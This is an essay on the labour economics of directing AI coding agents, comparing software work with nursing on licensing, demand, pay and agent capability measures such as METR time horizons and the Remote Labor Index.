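Autor thinks demand for computer code is "almost limitless" and will rise further as AI makes it cheaper. Accounting is an encouraging precedent. In 2017 the economist Carl Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne put the chance that computers could take over accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation at 97 percent or more. According to the National Academies, employment in these occupations still grew by 19 percent over the next seven years, and doubled from 0.6 million to 1.2 million between 1990 and 2024.

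This seems to contradict Autor and Thompson's finding that the number of bookkeepers fell. The larger figure appears to count everyone at firms that sell these services, so it would rise if a company closed its own accounts office and hired one of those firms. It shows that an industry can grow despite software, but not that clerks kept their jobs.

Demand must also grow faster than output per worker. If agents let each person produce three times as much and customers want only twice as much, a third of the jobs disappear. This condition is easier to meet at present, because the output of code has grown much more than the output of finished software. Demirer and colleagues found only about 30 percent more releases, and customers might well absorb that. But they also found that many new apps had almost no users, so more software doesn't prove that people want it.

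Software lacks two advantages that nursing had. Insurers and the government paid for much of the growth in hospital care, and each extra patient needed more hours of nursing. Once a program exists, a million more people can use it with little extra labour, so software use can grow a lot without creating many jobs. Employment can even shrink when demand does not. Americans did not eat less over the twentieth century, but farming went from employing about 35 percent of workers in 1900 to about 1 percent in 2022.

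### Will harm lead to a licence?

Carollo and colleagues found that states licensed occupations earlier when the work could hurt customers, and faulty software can hurt them too. California's register of AI auditors suggests that legislators will regulate people as well as products when the danger seems serious enough.

Faulty software has been hurting people for decades, yet no state requires ordinary programmers to hold a licence. States began requiring licences for nurses after nursing associations had campaigned for about seventy years, when approved schools and a common exam were already in place. No comparable group is campaigning to license people who direct AI agents, and many of those people would risk losing their jobs if such a campaign succeeded.

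A private certificate may spread without a law requiring it. Kleiner and colleagues reported that, at the time of their study, nurse practitioners needed no licence beyond the registered nurse's, but the practitioners' own association estimated that 97 percent held a national certificate. However, these nurses were already licensed and worked in a field where states strictly regulated who could do what. Software companies have no such reason to ask for a certificate.

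Software is also easier to inspect than care. A company can run a program on a copy of its data, test it on thousands of simulated customers, and go back to the old version if it fails. A hospital can't give one patient two treatments and keep the better result, so it has to know in advance that the nurse is competent, whereas a software buyer can partly judge the product itself. Testing still misses faults that appear only in real use, and copying the program spreads them. A nurse who gives the wrong dose harms one patient, but a security hole in a popular program exposes every customer at once. Inspecting the program before its release deals with that danger more directly than licensing everyone who worked on it.

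A licence for writing software would also be hard to enforce. A nurse has to be where the patient is, so a foreign nurse working in Ohio needs an Ohio licence. A developer in another country can direct the same AI agent as a developer in Ohio and sell the software in Ohio. A state could control who installs software in its own hospitals and power stations, but not who writes it.

### Who would set the credentials and the pay?

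The history of nursing mostly supports the idea that employers and schools have more say over credentials than practitioners do. Hospitals blocked a compulsory degree and then preferred graduates when hiring, while community colleges defended the two-year route. Programmers' associations had even less influence over who got a job.

Doctors are the exception, and they have used their power against nurse practitioners. When Missouri considered letting nurse practitioners prescribe controlled drugs, the state's medical association wanted to cap prescriptions at perhaps three to five days' supply, so that patients would still have to see a doctor. Software engineers might like to limit newcomers in a similar way, but they have no licensing board to do it with.

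Hospitals could also hold down nurses' pay because they dominated local labour markets (monopsony). Software workers can more easily work for a company in another city, which weakens any one employer's power over them but also makes them compete with people in lower-wage countries.

The companies that make coding agents could have influence that nobody had over nursing, because they can decide what their tools will do and for whom. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing legitimate work in those fields can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. This resembles a private scope of practice, except that Anthropic approves organisations rather than individuals and is concerned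 with misuse rather than competence. If AI companies ever tied access to an exam, their exam could matter more than a university's or an association's.

### How fast agents are improving

Whether the work will still need people depends on how much agents can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures this by the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which they call the model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though it may finish them much faster.

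The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. At that rate, horizons grow in a year by a factor of

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10.

American engineering boards needed about three years to revise an exam. The same rate would give ten doublings in that time, or a factor of about 1,000. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but a board would have to write its questions without knowing which tasks people would still do.

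ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, since some tasks had few human attempts and some had no successful ones. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. The time horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

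Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The early part of the trend so looks more impressive than it was, but today's best models are well past that range.

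A more serious objection is that the tasks are tidier than real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as self-contained and well specified, with clear criteria for success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from such tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use agents internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from Naam's method, which estimates the horizons from a different index of AI ability, and from real tasks that nobody could have completed as requested. Even a much smaller gap would mean that people still do a good deal of work supplying context and clarifying what is wanted.

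The Remote Labor Index avoids some of this difficulty by using real freelance projects that clients paid people to do. It measures how often an agent's result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when researchers introduced the index in October 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent in November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 percent.

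Suppose a client can pay a freelancer $500 for a project, or try an agent for $20 first and hire the freelancer only if the agent fails. Someone has to judge the agent's result, which costs c. With the agent succeeding 2.5 percent of the time, the average cost is

20 + c + 0.975 × 500 ≈ $508 + c,

so the agent isn't worth trying even if checking is free. At 41.3 percent, the cost falls to

20 + c + 0.587 × 500 ≈ $314 + c,

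and the client saves money as long as checking costs less than about $186. An improvement in agents can therefore create work for people who can judge the results, even as it takes work from freelancers.

### Will agents check the work too?

A job made up mostly of checking lasts only as long as people check better or more cheaply than machines. Some evidence suggests that checking isn't especially hard to automate. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures for agents working inside the company. They handled 79 percent of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce new models, and completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in software for running finished models. Watching a training run is a narrow kind of checking, but the agents did it better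 than they did these coding tasks.

Agents do worse where success is hard to define. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI companies improve models partly by rewarding answers that a computer can check, which works well for mathematics and code but poorly for questions such as which research project to start.

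Software work involves both kinds of checking. A computer can test whether a password link expires after an hour. It can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification, much as it can check the formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude Fable 5.2 produced in 30 hours. But neither a test nor a proof can establish that an hour was the right limit for this shop's customers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division in its laboratories, where agents carry out well-defined research tasks while people set priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still working under human supervision, by March 2028.

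People may also stop checking before machines can do it as well as they can. Let f be the share of changes with a serious fault, L the cost of a fault that nobody catches, and c the cost of having a person check one change. If the person catches every fault, checking is worth paying for when

f × L > c.

Suppose a check costs $50. If a fault takes down a booking page for a morning and costs $1,000, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than 5 percent of changes are faulty. If a fault in an infusion pump costs $1 million, checking is worthwhile until fewer than one change in 20,000 is faulty. As agents improve, companies should therefore drop human review of ordinary software long before they drop it for dangerous systems. Real reviewers miss some faults, so their checks are worth less than this calculation assumes, and an automated reviewer that finds most faults would further reduce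 the share of faulty changes that reach them.

Bedside nursing is safer from this kind of automation because the nurse also has to act on what she finds. Heart monitors took over the continuous watching of patients in the 1960s, but hospitals still needed a nurse to reach the bed and shock the heart. A nurse who notices a patient's skin breaking down has to turn him. An AI agent that finds a fault in a program can usually repair it too, so automating the check may remove the need for a person altogether.

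In 2024 Autor thought that useful robots for unpredictable physical work were still far off, and cited the slow progress of driverless cars. Driverless taxis have since begun regular service in several American cities, which weakens his example, but driving is a very different task from lifting a frightened patient out of bed.

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expect a similar difference, with 13.2 percent more jobs for registered nurses and 4.5 percent fewer for software developers. One forecaster attributed the developers' decline partly to their having "virtually no chance of legal protections". But the forecasts for other occupations suggest that a licence matters less than physical work. Lawyers, who have one of the strongest licences, are forecast to lose 12.7 percent of their jobs, while restaurant servers, who need little formal training, are forecast to gain 11 percent.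 These forecasts are opinions, but they suggest that nursing's growth owes more to the physical care patients need and an ageing population than to its credentials.

### Three possible outcomes

The premises could fail in different combinations, which leaves three main possibilities for people who direct coding agents.

| Outcome | What would produce it | The sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer, better-paid specialists | Agents do the building, but finding their faults still takes an expert | Employment falls while pay rises for people with the same experience |
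| A large, lower-paid workforce | People without programming training can direct and check agents, and demand for software grows quickly | Employment rises, relative pay falls and many recruits come from outside programming |
| No distinct occupation | Agents need little checking, or people in every occupation direct them | Job titles disappear, and directing agents becomes a task in other jobs |

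Bookkeepers went through the first of these changes when software took over their simpler work. The fall in hiring of junior developers fits the same pattern, but experienced developers' pay has not clearly risen yet. Average pay would be a misleading sign, because it also rises when companies stop hiring beginners.

The cost of running agents also favours specialists. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day. The median American developer earned about $133,000 in 2024, or roughly $510 per working day. At those rates, the agents cost more than forty times as much as the person directing them, so hiring a cheaper engineer could lose a company money if she wasted more computing. Few companies spend nearly this much, so the argument is weaker for ordinary business software.

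Software work would most resemble nursing if it employed a large workforce. Software developers were slightly less than 1 percent of American workers in 2022, according to the National Academies, while registered nurses are about 2 percent. The occupation would have to roughly double to match nursing. If it also paid like nursing, the median worker would earn about 30 percent less than the median developer did in 2024. That would still be a good wage nationally, and many recruits would be better off than in their previous jobs. Stock clerks fared worse, since their real pay fell as their numbers grew. So far there is more evidence that outsiders can make software with agents than that companies are hiring them to do it.

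Employers added prompt engineering to existing jobs instead of hiring many people for it. If directing agents likewise becomes part of every job, official figures will be slow to show it, because payroll records list a person as a manager or an accountant whatever she asks an agent to build. Job advertisements are a better place to look. They would also help distinguish an AI skill that everybody needs from one that nobody needs any more, since employers would keep asking only for the first.

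The outcome could also differ by type of software. A hospital might pay a specialist well to review the code in its infusion pumps, while a nurse there asks an agent to build a program for swapping shifts.
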